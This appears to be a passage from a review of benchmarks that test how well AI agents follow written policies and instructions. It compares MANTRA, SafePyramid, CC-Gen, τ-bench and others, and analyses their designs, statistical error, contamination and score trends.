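*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) looks for errors by having GPT-5.4 formalise the same passage of a manual in two ways and comparing the results. In the main example, an office worker needs a monitor that the company has in stock. GPT-5.4 writes checks for this case. For example, the agent must look at the inventory before assigning a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor, and must not order a new one. Separately, GPT-5.4 writes a model of the whole passage, which states when the agent may use each tool and what using it changes.

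Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, then searches for sequences of tool calls on which the two versions disagree:

- If a sequence passes all the checks but uses a tool when the model forbids it, the checks may be too loose or the model too strict.
- If the model allows a sequence that fails exactly one check, that check may be too strict.

For example, if the model requires the agent to look at the inventory before assigning a worker but the checks omit this, Z3 returns a sequence in which the agent assigns a worker without looking. GPT-5.4 then decides which of the two to correct, and the search runs again, for up to five rounds.

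When Z3 finds no conflict, it has proved that none of the kind it searched for exists in any sequence of up to 16 calls, which is much stronger than trying a few examples. But Z3 doesn't take the manual as input, so it can't prove that either version matches it. If the manual requires approval for purchases above $500 and both versions require it for purchases of $500 or more, Z3 finds no conflict even though both are wrong. It also can't resolve an ambiguous sentence that GPT-5.4 interprets the same way twice.

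Because one model writes both versions, the same mistake could appear in both. Anand and colleagues read all the cases that passed and found no shared mistakes, though they removed a few cases with other problems. They acknowledge that the method does not fully certify that a test matches the original document.

Of the 703 cases generated from six manuals, 285 passed the filter. For the longest manual, a cabin safety guide of 16,644 words, only 43 of 164 passed. The filter may favour easy cases, because complicated rules leave more places for the two versions to differ.

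Anand and colleagues tested six models, running each task five times, and none followed the procedures very reliably. In about 76% of the failed checks, the agent never made a required call or a call that another step depended on. All the models found the τ²-bench domains harder than the other three, although the τ²-bench manuals were relatively short. Anand and colleagues attribute this to more complicated tools. They can make a task draw on more passages, or on less closely linked ones, but their main results compare manuals, which also differ in subject, length and tools.

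### Content policies at three levels

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can read a content policy and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then list every rule the conversation breaks. The model does not talk to a customer or use tools.

The benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies:

- At L0, the model can judge each rule independently.
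- L1 adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter. In one conversation about privacy, the user's research plans trigger a requirement for written consent, so advice that was otherwise acceptable now breaks a rule.
- L2 rewrites the rules using invented concepts, which the prompt defines. The model can't rely on what it already knows about safety policies.

The main measure is the rule matching rate. For a threshold *t*, the model's list counts as a match if:

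max(rules missed, rules wrongly listed) ≤ (1 − *t*) × (rules actually broken)

The rate is the share of cases that match, averaged over thresholds of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. If a conversation breaks six rules, the thresholds allow up to 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0 missed rules, and the same numbers of wrongly listed rules. A model that finds five of the six rules and wrongly lists one other passes the first two thresholds and scores 50%, while a model that misses two rules scores zero.

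GPT-5.5 had the highest overall rate, 54.2%, and listed exactly the right rules in 34.9% of cases. In another version, the model judges one rule at a time and is given the relevant parts of the policy. The table compares the rule matching rates, in per cent, of GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open model designed to apply custom safety policies.

| Level | Rules per policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | Safeguard, whole policy | Safeguard, one rule at a time |
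|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16.1 | 70.7 | 64.5 | 56.8 | 65.3 |
| L1 | 28.7 | 56.8 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 64.7 |
| L2 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 32.1 | 2.1 | 27.2 |
| Overall | – | 54.2 | 55.5 | 23.6 | 52.4 |

GPT-5.5's overall score hardly changed, although its score rose 13 points at L1 and fell six at L0. With the relevant text gathered for them, neither model did noticeably worse at L1 than at L0. Their trouble with exceptions and conditions therefore seems to come mostly from finding interacting rules and keeping track of them across a whole policy. At L2, gathering the text did not help GPT-5.5, and Safeguard still scored far below its L1 result.

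Every level uses the same conversations, so harder conversations can't explain the decline. But the average input also grows from 1,600 tokens at L0 to 4,300 at L2, and a different language model wrote the policies for each level.

Some labels in the answer key may be wrong. Language models set them by majority vote, and experts agreed with more than 90% of those they reviewed. Even if only 1% of the labels were wrong, and the errors were independent, a flawless model would match the key exactly for just 75% of L1 policies. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the task.

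### Evidence on workflow depth

Using CC-Gen, their policy generator, Liu and colleagues found that agents do worse as workflow depth increases. Of these benchmarks, SafePyramid comes closest to testing the same effect. An exception adds a decision to a rule, much as another "if" does in a refund procedure. But L1 policies also have more rules than L0 policies, which could lower the scores even if exceptions were no harder than other rules. A model with an independent 96.2% chance of judging each rule correctly would match GPT-5.5's exact-match rate of 54.0% at L0. At L1, with 28.7 rules, the same model would get 33% of cases exactly right, close to GPT-5.5's actual 35.3%.

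The number of rules does not explain all the results so easily. The same calculation predicts 32% at L1 for Grok 4.3, which scored 19.3%. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting tested to the highest also made little difference to its rule matching rate at L0, but added 5.5 points at L1 and 14.5 at L2, which are harder. This fits the idea that interacting rules require more reasoning, although longer policies could have the same effect.

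SOPBench and IntellAgent also show declines as the number of requirements grows, but that number can grow without any extra nesting. GPT-4o's steady pass rate in SOPBench therefore doesn't rule out a decline at greater workflow depth.

The fall at L2 is better evidence about the effect of unfamiliar terms than about the effect of nesting depth, because an agent could struggle with such terms even in a policy with no nested rules. The result may matter to a company that names its own fare types and membership schemes.

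MANTRA and PolicyGym differ too much from CC-Gen to support or contradict its result, because MANTRA's manuals differ in many ways at once and each PolicyGym violation depends on a single call. Their scores also can't be compared directly with SafePyramid's. For example, a model in PolicyGym may have to avoid one bad transfer, while a model in SafePyramid may have to list six broken rules out of thirty. Claude Sonnet 5 avoided forbidden calls in about 86% of PolicyGym's attack episodes, and GPT-5.5 had a rule matching rate of 54.2% on SafePyramid.

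## How the designs compare on tools, length, data and complexity

The table compares the designs of the four widely cited benchmarks, two successors to τ-bench, and CC-Gen, the generator that Liu and colleagues built. It compares designs because scores are rarely directly comparable between benchmarks with different tasks and scoring.

| Benchmark | Items | Distinct policies or prompts | Typical length | Tools | Turns | Scoring | Complexity characterised | Complexity controlled |
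|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 541 prompts | 36 words | None | One | Programs | By constraint type | No |
| ComplexBench | 1,150 | 1,150 instructions | 477 Chinese characters | None | One | Language model and programs | By composition and nesting depth | Only which branch is correct |
| AgentIF | 707 | 50 system prompts | 1,723 words | Described | One | Language model and programs | By constraint type and form | No |
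| τ-bench | 165 | 2 policies | About 1,000 tokens | Executed | Many | Final database and required information | No | No |
| τ²-bench | 279 | 3 policies | About 1,000 tokens (airline, retail) | Executed, some by the customer | Many | Final database, required information or assertions | By number of faults (telecom) | Number of faults, not rules |
| τ-Knowledge | 97 | 1 knowledge base of 698 documents | 194,562 tokens | Executed, but the agent must find most of them first | Many | Final database | By documents needed | Amount of text supplied, not rules |
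| CC-Gen | Unlimited | Unlimited, from templates | About 1,700 words (printed sample) | Executed | One request | Full sequence of tool calls | By workflow depth, task types, number of databases and complexity of requests | Workflow depth, task types and number of databases |

Most entries come from the benchmarks' own papers, but Qi and colleagues counted the words in IFEval's prompts, and Liu and colleagues estimated the length of τ-bench's policies. The ComplexBench figure of 477 characters is an average over all the groups of instructions that Wen and colleagues report. Qi and colleagues list a similar number for ComplexBench, 448, but in words, so they probably counted each Chinese character as a word. AgentIF also mixes Chinese and English instructions, so its 1,723 words may include Chinese characters counted the same way.

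### Checking an influential comparison

In their October 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues compare CC-Gen with eight earlier benchmarks. They list the number of items in each and mark whether it has each of six features, including tool use, a long policy document, and characterised and controlled complexity. They mark only CC-Gen as having all six.

The item counts are reliable, but the ticks and crosses are less so. Seven of the eight benchmarks have the same counts in Qi and colleagues' paper, and τ-bench's 165 is the total for its two domains.

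τ-bench has a tick for a long policy document and AgentIF has a cross, although τ-bench's policies have about 1,000 tokens and AgentIF's instructions average 1,723 words. AgentIF's are longer even if that figure is really a token count. AgentOrca, which has written rules for a bank and a library, also has a cross, although its average length is 1,144 words by Qi and colleagues' count. CC-Gen has a tick, and the sample policy in Liu and colleagues' appendix is almost exactly as long in words as the average AgentIF instruction. It has more tokens per word, however, because it is full of names like "layer-3-attribute-8".

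Liu and colleagues may have meant the column to show whether a benchmark has a policy document at all. They define a policy document as a long text that sets out an agent's tasks, completion rules, tool instructions and examples. That definition fits many of AgentIF's system prompts well, although a coding assistant's system prompt may not seem like a policy in the way an airline's rules do.

ComplexBench appears to have a tick for tool use, as τ-bench does. If so, the tick is a mistake, because ComplexBench scores only the text of a response. Qi and colleagues give ComplexBench a cross for tool constraints.

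FollowBench has a cross for characterised complexity, although Jiang and colleagues built it around five graded levels and its title, as printed in Liu and colleagues' reference list, includes the word "multi-level". AgentIF has a tick in the same column, presumably because it sorts constraints by type, but IFEval has a cross and sorts its constraints into 25 types.

The comparison also leaves out τ²-bench, which Barres and colleagues had published four months earlier and whose generator controls the number of faults in a task. It omits IntellAgent too, which generates cases at a chosen difficulty. It uses the original version of AgentOrca, although Liu and colleagues' reference list already gives the title of its larger successor, SOPBench. Their citation for IFEval leads to a different paper, about how well language models judge responses.

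### What a tick leaves out

Liu and colleagues do not give a cut-off for ticking a benchmark as "long". Any cut-off low enough to include τ-bench would also include AgentIF, and would group τ-bench with the banking documents that Shi and colleagues wrote for τ-Knowledge, which are nearly 200 times as long. Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents* tests agents on a 100-page company handbook, or about 67,000 tokens at 500 words a page. By that standard, neither τ-bench's policies nor CC-Gen's sample would count as long.

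Benchmarks with the same tick can also differ greatly. AgentIF and τ-bench both have a tick for tool use, but AgentIF only describes its tools, while a wrong call in τ-bench changes a customer's booking. Similarly, a generator that adds more faults to a phone could get the same tick for controlled complexity as one that adds conditions to a refund rule.

The choice of columns also affects how the benchmarks compare. Wen and colleagues and Qi and colleagues published similar comparisons, and in each one only the team's own benchmark has every feature. Each team compared benchmarks on the features it had set out to add, so a full row of ticks does not show that a benchmark is better overall. Qi and colleagues have a column for whether the instructions are realistic or synthetic. Liu and colleagues have no such column, and CC-Gen would count as synthetic. They also have no column for conversations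 with several turns, which τ-bench includes and CC-Gen does not.

### The distinctions that hold up

Liu and colleagues are right that IFEval has neither tools nor a long policy, and that τ-bench does not label its tasks by complexity. The other two columns in their table concern models that have learned a policy in training. CC-Gen can generate both questions about such a policy's details and tasks in which part of the policy has changed. These features matter less to a company that keeps its policy in the prompt.

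The most important distinction is that none of the eight earlier benchmarks lets a tester set the workflow depth of the rules. Nor does τ²-bench. In CC-Gen, the agent completes a task by calling a tool with several arguments, each of which it has to work out from the policy. A policy at task level five has five types of task with five arguments each. At that level, the success rates of two of the five models were:

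| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 62% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 35% | 6% |

The other three models also did worse at each step. One wrong argument fails the task, so small losses of accuracy on each argument compound. If errors were independent, Qwen3-32B's fall from 82% to 53% in task success would mean a fall from about 96% to 88% on each argument.

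The control is less complete than a tick suggests. Liu and colleagues trained models to work with a short identifier in place of the policy, which shortened the input by up to 97.3%, with the largest reduction at high complexity. Deeper policies are therefore probably longer too, and their length could cause some of the decline. Raising the task level also increases both the number of task types and the number of arguments per type. A policy at level 5 defines 25 arguments (5 types with 5 each), while one at level 12 defines 144 (12 types with 12 each).

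The settings also do not fully determine how hard a test is. At depth one and task level five, Qwen3-8B succeeded 85% of the time in a preliminary experiment but 59% in the main one. Liu and colleagues do not explain the gap, but they let the complexity of the customers' requests vary, which may have contributed. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore safer than comparisons between experiments with the same settings.

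### Realism against control

Qi and colleagues made AgentIF realistic by using the system prompts of existing agents. They could not easily vary those prompts, because each change might alter the constraints and the correct response, and they acknowledge that AgentIF already needs a lot of checking by hand. Liu and colleagues generate their rules with a program, which gives them more control and lets them calculate the right answer at any depth.

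CC-Gen's sample policy looks little like customer service. It has three layers of numbered profiles and no flights or refunds, and one argument is "the sum of even values among" three attributes and the number 78. Only one of the 25 arguments in this depth-one sample has an explicit if-else condition. The others mostly require arithmetic or copying a value.

Abstract rules have the advantage that a model cannot guess them. GPT-4o kept most of its score on τ-bench's retail tasks without the policy, but common sense would not tell an agent to add up even numbers. Success on CC-Gen is therefore stronger evidence that an agent used the policy, though weaker evidence of how it would handle a real company's rules, where common sense helps with some and misleads on others.

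Barres and colleagues combined the two approaches in telecom, using familiar phone problems and a controlled number of faults. Shi and colleagues did the same by writing realistic bank documents from a structured table of products. With the table, they can check, for example, that only one savings account meets a customer's requirements. But they defined each product separately and let products interact only when a task required it. Real policies also contain accidental interactions, like the upgrade workaround in τ-bench's airline policy.

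### Checkability against breadth of rules

IFEval tests only requirements that a program can check, such as word counts. ComplexBench and AgentIF also use a language model as a judge to test tone, helpfulness and completeness, so the judge's mistakes can affect their scores.

Yao and colleagues score τ-bench objectively by comparing databases, so the score doesn't cover rules that do not affect the final records. Barres and colleagues added other kinds of checks to τ²-bench, including checks of statements about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". But they scored their new telecom domain using only assertions about the final state, so following or breaking a rule about how to treat the customer does not affect the score.

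CC-Gen counts a task as a success only if the agent correctly carries out the whole reference sequence of tool calls. This should catch skipped lookups, but it could also fail an agent that reaches the right result by another permitted route. The method suits CC-Gen's rules because they specify exact numbers, but it could not measure whether an agent explained a refusal clearly. When Liu and colleagues test whether a model can explain parts of a policy, they too use a language model, which scores each answer from 0 to 5.

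### Many items against many policies

τ-bench has about 80 tasks per policy and τ²-bench about 90, while Shi and colleagues wrote all 97 of their tasks for one bank. AgentIF has only about 14 queries for each of its 50 system prompts. ComplexBench has a separate text for every item, although some differ only in a condition.

Many tasks on one policy can show which of its rules cause trouble. If an agent is tested on only 14 queries, some of its conditional rules may never apply. But a result from one policy may not hold for another. Deleting the policy lowered GPT-4o's score much more on τ-bench's airline tasks than on its retail tasks. If Yao and colleagues had built only the retail domain, they might have concluded that the written policy hardly mattered.

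When a benchmark runs tools, each new policy takes a lot of work to build. Barres and colleagues had language models draft the business requirements, code and tests for the telecom domain, then corrected the results by hand. Even with that help, they added only one domain. Qi and colleagues could include 50 agents partly because they did not have to make the agents' tools work.

CC-Gen may only partly avoid this trade-off. It can generate any number of policies and any number of tasks for each, but the policies come from the same templates and use the same kinds of profiles and tools. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of databases from three to ten, Qwen3-8B's success rate stayed between 87% and 91%. A hundred CC-Gen policies might still differ less from each other than τ-bench's airline policy differs from its retail one.

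## What a fixed number of test items can show about capability trends

A trend in capability can mean a change in scores across successive models, or a change in one model's score as its tasks become more complex. Measuring the second kind requires enough items at each level of complexity, not just enough in total to compare models. Most benchmarks have few items at the hardest levels. For example, only ten of τ²-bench's telecom tasks have eight or nine faults, and only 46 of ComplexBench's instructions have Selections nested three or more deep.

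### The error from having few items

Suppose an agent passes 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. If another team wrote 50 different tasks for the same airline, the agent would probably get a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates how far a score typically falls from the one an unlimited supply of such tasks would give. For items that an agent either passes or fails, it is:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

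Here *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of items. This table uses *p* = 0.5, which gives the largest error.

| Benchmark | Items | Standard error (points) | Smallest gap that two separate samples would usually reveal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline only | 50 | 7.1 | 28 |
| τ-bench, both domains | 165 | 3.9 | 15 |
| IFEval | 541 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| AgentIF | 707 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
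| ComplexBench | 1,150 | 1.5 | 5.8 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a score of 50% on the airline tasks is compatible with a true rate from 36% to 64%.

"Usually" in the last column means 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none. To detect a gap of δ between two models that each attempt a separate sample of items once, a tester needs this many items per model:

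*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ δ²

Detecting a five-point gap between models that score around 50% requires about 1,570 items (7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025), which is more than any of the four benchmarks has.

Detecting a five-point drop between two levels of complexity also takes 1,570 items at each level. Finding out whether a newer model declines less steeply than an older one takes more, because each decline is a difference between two uncertain scores. Detecting a five-point difference between the declines takes about 3,140 items per model at each level.

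These formulas treat the items as random draws from a much larger pool, an assumption that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) states explicitly. Yao and colleagues wrote and selected τ-bench's tasks by hand, so the standard error is only an approximation. It also can't account for kinds of customer request that nobody thought to include.

### Pairing and repetition

Two models that take the same test often find the same items hard. Miller recommends using this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item and calculating the standard error of the differences:

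Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The more the two models agree about which items are hard, the larger the covariance and the smaller the error. But an agent's result on a single attempt also depends on luck, which the models do not share. Repeating each item *K* times averages out some of the luck:

Var(mean score) = (*V*_task + *V*_run ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

*V*_task is the variation in difficulty between tasks, and *V*_run is the variation between attempts at the same task. Only *V*_run shrinks with repetition.

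In one of Miller's illustrations, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items, which makes *V*_task 1/12 and *V*_run 1/6. If two models' chances have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a five-point gap takes:

| Design | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Separate samples, one attempt each | 1,570 |
| Same items, one attempt each | 1,310 |
| Same items, four attempts each | 520 |
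| Same items, unlimited attempts | 260 |

Pairing alone therefore helps only a little, but combining it with repeated attempts cuts the number of tasks needed by two-thirds or more. With 50 tasks, however, even unlimited attempts would reliably reveal only gaps of about 11 points or more.

In a sample-size example that assumes no variation between attempts, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, and suggests at least 1,000 for a new test. The calculation contains an arithmetic error, because a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance of the difference and Miller reduces it by only a third. The correct figure is about 730.

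Results from a real agent show the same limit on repetition. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, ran GPT 5.4 four times on each of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. Its pass^1 was 64.0% and its pass^2 was 53.0%. Since pass^2 is the average of the squared chances of success, these two numbers are enough to estimate both kinds of variation:

- *V*_run = 0.640 − 0.530 = 0.110
- *V*_task = 0.530 − 0.640² = 0.120

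With 50 tasks, the standard error is 6.8 points for one attempt per task, 5.4 for four and 4.9 for unlimited attempts. Using 400 conversations for eight attempts at each task would give a standard error of 5.2 points, compared with 2.4 for one attempt at each of 400 different tasks.

The spread between runs can make a small test look more precise than it is. GPT 5.4's four runs scored 62%, 62%, 64% and 68%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Kang and colleagues call such spreads the "natural noise floor" for judging their results. But every run used the same 50 tasks, so the spread doesn't include the error from the choice of tasks, which is about twice as large.

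*evalci* (2026) warns that treating repeated attempts as independent observations understates the error, and describes a Python library for comparing models that guards against this mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The correct errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

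### Prompts and policies that items share

Because AgentIF's 707 instructions share 50 system prompts, a model that misreads one prompt's output format may fail most of the 14 or so instructions that use it. Clustered standard errors allow for this. With equal groups, the correction is:

SE_clustered = SE × √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of items per group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. For AgentIF, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard error from 1.9 to 2.9 points, and 0.3 would raise it to 4.2. If a model always followed either all or none of a prompt's instructions, the standard error would be 7.1 points, the same as for 50 independent items.

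Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for correlations between related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary error of 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering increased the error by only 10%.

In AgentIF's original results, QwQ-32B, o1-mini and GPT-4o had instruction success rates within one point of each other, so their order means little. A comparison of all 15 models would need to account for both the shared instructions and the shared prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach to several language models, using a statistical model with a separate effect for each group of related questions.

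All 50 of τ-bench's airline tasks share one policy, so their results cannot show how much scores vary between policies. The 7.1-point error applies only to an agent's score on other tasks under that policy. The uncertainty about its score under another airline's policy is larger by an unknown amount.

### A gain of three tasks

Kang and colleagues' main result is a good test of these ideas. Their system, PolicyGuard, gives a second language model the policy and the conversation whenever an agent is about to change the database. This verifier either allows the change or blocks it with a message about what the agent should do next. The table shows how many of the 50 airline tasks each agent completed in all four attempts.

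| Agent | Without PolicyGuard | With PolicyGuard | Change in pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 23 | 29 | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | 39 | +6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 30 | +12 points |

Sonnet's six-point gain amounts to three tasks. McNemar's test, which compares paired pass-or-fail results, ignores every task on which both versions of the agent had the same result. If PolicyGuard made no difference, each remaining task would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. At best, three tasks improved and none got worse. Three coin tosses land the same way a quarter of the time, so this result alone could not be statistically significant. For GPT 5.4, the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from 2 to 24 points.

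The team therefore pooled the three agents. In total, 20 results improved and five got worse:

*Z* = (20 − 5) ÷ √(20 + 5) = 3.0

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. The paper reports six pooled comparisons, which increases the risk that at least one looks significant by chance. Evalci corrects for this with Holm's method, and the overall result would remain significant, with an adjusted probability of about 1%.

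A more serious weakness is that the 25 changed results come from the same 50 tasks. If PolicyGuard helps one agent with a customer who lies about their membership status, it may help all three, and the test would then count one fact about one task three times. If every change occurred in all three agents, *Z* would fall to 3 ÷ √3, or 1.7, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The true overlap is probably smaller, but it can't be determined from the published totals. The team could have allowed for the overlap by resampling whole tasks and keeping the three agents' results together, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does with questions and their paraphrases.

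Kang and colleagues also ran Sonnet four more times in each condition because its gain was the smallest. Over all eight attempts, its average success rate rose by 4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 7.5. This is modest evidence of a real improvement, but in average single-attempt success, not pass^4. Collecting more data after seeing a weak result raises the risk of a false positive, even though the team says it had specified the measure in advance.

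The gain is clearest on tasks where the agent should refuse. On these, 13 results improved, none got worse, and every agent reached a perfect pass^4. On tasks that called for a permitted change, seven results improved and five got worse, a difference easily explained by chance. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard added only one task out of 114 in each of the retail and telecom domains. These results are fairly strong evidence that PolicyGuard helps agents refuse forbidden airline changes, but weak evidence of a general improvement.

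### Scores since launch

The table gives an early score and a later one for IFEval and the τ-bench family.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 76.9% (GPT-4, 2023) | 95.0% (Qwen3.5-27B, June 2026) |
| τ-bench airline | 35.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 70.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| τ²-bench airline | 56% (GPT-4.1, 2025) | 79.9% (Claude Fable 5, October 2026) |
| τ²-bench telecom | 34% (GPT-4.1, 2025) | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
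| τ-Voice | 30% (gpt-realtime-1.0, August 2025) | 67% (grok-voice-think-fast-1.0, April 2026) |
| τ-Knowledge | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, early 2026) | 51.3% (December 2026) |

The later airline and telecom scores come from LLM Stats' *TAU-bench Airline* and *Tau2 Telecom* and OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline*. Ray and colleagues report both voice scores. These rises are too large to be due to chance, but differences between the models may not explain all of them.

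The telecom domain was saturated within a year of its release. LLM Stats lists GPT-5.4 at 98.9%, just behind Opus 4.6. If both developers ran all 114 tasks four times, the gap is two conversations out of 456.

Kang and colleagues report a very different result for GPT 5.4 on the same domain, a pass^4 of 19.3%. The stricter measure can't explain the gap. An agent that fails 1.1% of attempts would fail at least once in four attempts on at most 4.4% of tasks, so its pass^4 would be at least 95%. The two tests must have differed in something else, such as the model's reasoning effort or the agent program, and that affected the score far more than most differences between competing models do.

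The program that runs the model can have a similar effect in the original airline domain. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard lists o4-mini at high reasoning effort twice, at 56% with τ-bench's own tool-calling program and at 18%, presumably with the general-purpose program in which GPT-4.1 scored 16%. Steel, a site that tracks benchmark scores, warns that prompts, tool descriptions and numbers of trials vary between organisations.

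OpenRouter, which sends requests to models hosted by different companies, runs τ²-bench's airline tasks to compare the hosts rather than the models. It reports 79.9% for Claude Fable 5, slightly below the 81.5% that Kang and colleagues measured for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The setups differ and the standard error is around 5 points, so the gap is not evidence that the newer model is worse.

The tests have also changed. GPT-4 played the customer in the original τ-bench, and GPT-4.1 does so by default in τ²-bench. The corrections in τ³-bench had an unknown effect on scores and could have raised or lowered them, because τ³-bench also tightened some scoring criteria.

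Errors in the original airline tasks also make high scores hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 70.0% equals 35 of the 50 tasks. Princeton HAL lists 24 of the 50 as flawed, which leaves 26 others, so at least nine of the model's successes, on average, were on tasks listed as flawed.

The trend in IFEval scores is unclear because of how developers report results and train for the test. GPT-4's launch score varied by more than eight points depending on the measure, so a later score is hard to compare with it unless the source names the measure used. Scores have risen 18 points since launch, but Li and colleagues achieved about the same gain just by training a small model on material from IFEval's prompts, so some of the rise probably reflects practice with IFEval's types of constraint.

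### Test items that leak into training

Practice with similar tasks is different from contamination, in which the test items themselves reach the model. In December 2025, the Princeton team removed one τ-bench agent from its leaderboard because the worked examples in its prompt included tasks from the test. The leak was in the agent program, so checking the model's training data would not have found it.

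Public test items can also enter training data by mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects an earlier statement about ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Anthropic had trained the model on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets, not the training set alone. The reported scores were still valid because they came from separate questions that Anthropic had not used in training.

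Publication dates can sometimes indicate whether a model could have seen a benchmark's tasks in training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 learned from public internet data up to May 2025. Yao and colleagues had published τ-bench almost a year earlier, but Barres and colleagues did not publish τ²-bench until June 2025. Opus 4.6 is therefore unlikely to have learned τ²-bench's telecom tasks from the public internet. But Anthropic also trains its models on data from contractors and data it generates itself, which could include similar tasks.

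### Consistency after saturation

A stricter measure can separate models whose ordinary scores have converged. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly across repeated tries, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%.

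The top five scores span about two points on the ordinary measure and 12 on the strict one. The strict measure is noisier because it is based on 136 families instead of 544 questions. Its standard error is about 3 points at the average score, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary measure if the questions were independent. Even so, the range is about four standard errors on the strict measure and less than three on the ordinary one.

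Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, and 73% of the remaining errors involved visual perception, so the strict scores don't estimate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. One category, with 52 prompts, overlaps with IFEval's subject because models must follow strict formatting instructions or avoid something they would naturally write.

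Kang and colleagues found a similar effect in customer service. With PolicyGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average success rate on airline tasks hardly changed (70.0% to 69.5%), but its pass^4 rose from 48% to 60%. Single-attempt scores alone would have shown no progress, although the agent had become more consistent.

### What a generator can fix

A benchmark generator can easily produce 1,570 items. It can also replace leaked items and adjust the difficulty of items, which matters as much as their number. Researchers in educational testing often assume that the log-odds of success equal a person's ability minus the item's difficulty. The information an item gives about ability is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success, so an item that a model has a 50% chance of passing is about 25 times as informative as one it has a 99% chance of passing.

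Generators can therefore replace tasks that have become too easy, like those in telecom, with harder ones, and replace tasks that are too hard with easier ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on CC-Gen had fallen to 6% at a workflow depth of three, so a fourth level could hardly lower it further. Starting from easier rules would leave more room to measure the decline as workflows get deeper.

A thousand generated queries on one policy are still not equivalent to a thousand policies. Suppose results under the same policy have a correlation of 0.1. The clustering formula then gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative about policies in general:

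| Design | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|
| 1 policy with 1,000 queries | 10 |
| 100 policies with 10 queries each | 526 |
| 1,000 policies with 1 query each | 1,000 |

With a single policy, the number never rises above 10, no matter how many queries the tester adds. A generator that also creates new policies, such as CC-Gen, can avoid this limit, but only for the kinds of policies its templates produce.

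Fresh items don't prevent training for the test either. A developer can use the same generator to make training data, just as developers have trained models on IFEval's constraint types. The model may then do well on new items from those templates without getting better at following other policies.

Adding items also doesn't correct errors in the answer key. If 3% of a generator's expected answers are wrong, a flawless agent scores about 97% whether the test has a hundred items or a hundred thousand. With a large sample, the confidence interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong number. Computing answers from the rules, as CC-Gen does, is less likely to introduce such errors than having a language model write the expected behaviour, as IntellAgent does.

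### The case for small fixed sets

A fixed set of tasks allows direct comparisons over time and between different kinds of agent. Ray and colleagues tested voice agents on the same 278 tasks as text agents, with the same tools, policies and scoring. They found that the best voice agent's score had risen from about 45% of the best text agents' score to about 79%. The largest single rise was 29 points in roughly two months, about seven times the standard error of the difference between two such scores, so a few hundred tasks are enough to detect a change of that size.

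If every developer generated different items, nobody could compare their results item by item. A shared set of generated items would solve this, but it would be fixed and could leak. A common compromise is to keep part of the test private. Kelly and colleagues have released only about a fifth of their questions, and Ray and colleagues withhold the voices used in official tests but let developers generate similar ones for practice.

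People can also check a small set thoroughly. Reviewers compared each of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks with the policy and the answer key, and found 24 flawed tasks. Removing them made the benchmark fairer but raised its standard error from 7.1 to 9.8 points at a score of 50%.

Writing more tasks of the same quality would be better, and running them can be cheap. Kang and colleagues paid about five cents per airline conversation with GPT 5.4, so 1,570 tasks would cost around $85. One Claude Opus 4.1 run on Princeton's leaderboard cost $180 for 50 tasks, and at that rate 1,570 tasks would cost about $5,700. Someone would first have to write 1,570 customer requests and confirm that the policy allows only one correct outcome for each.
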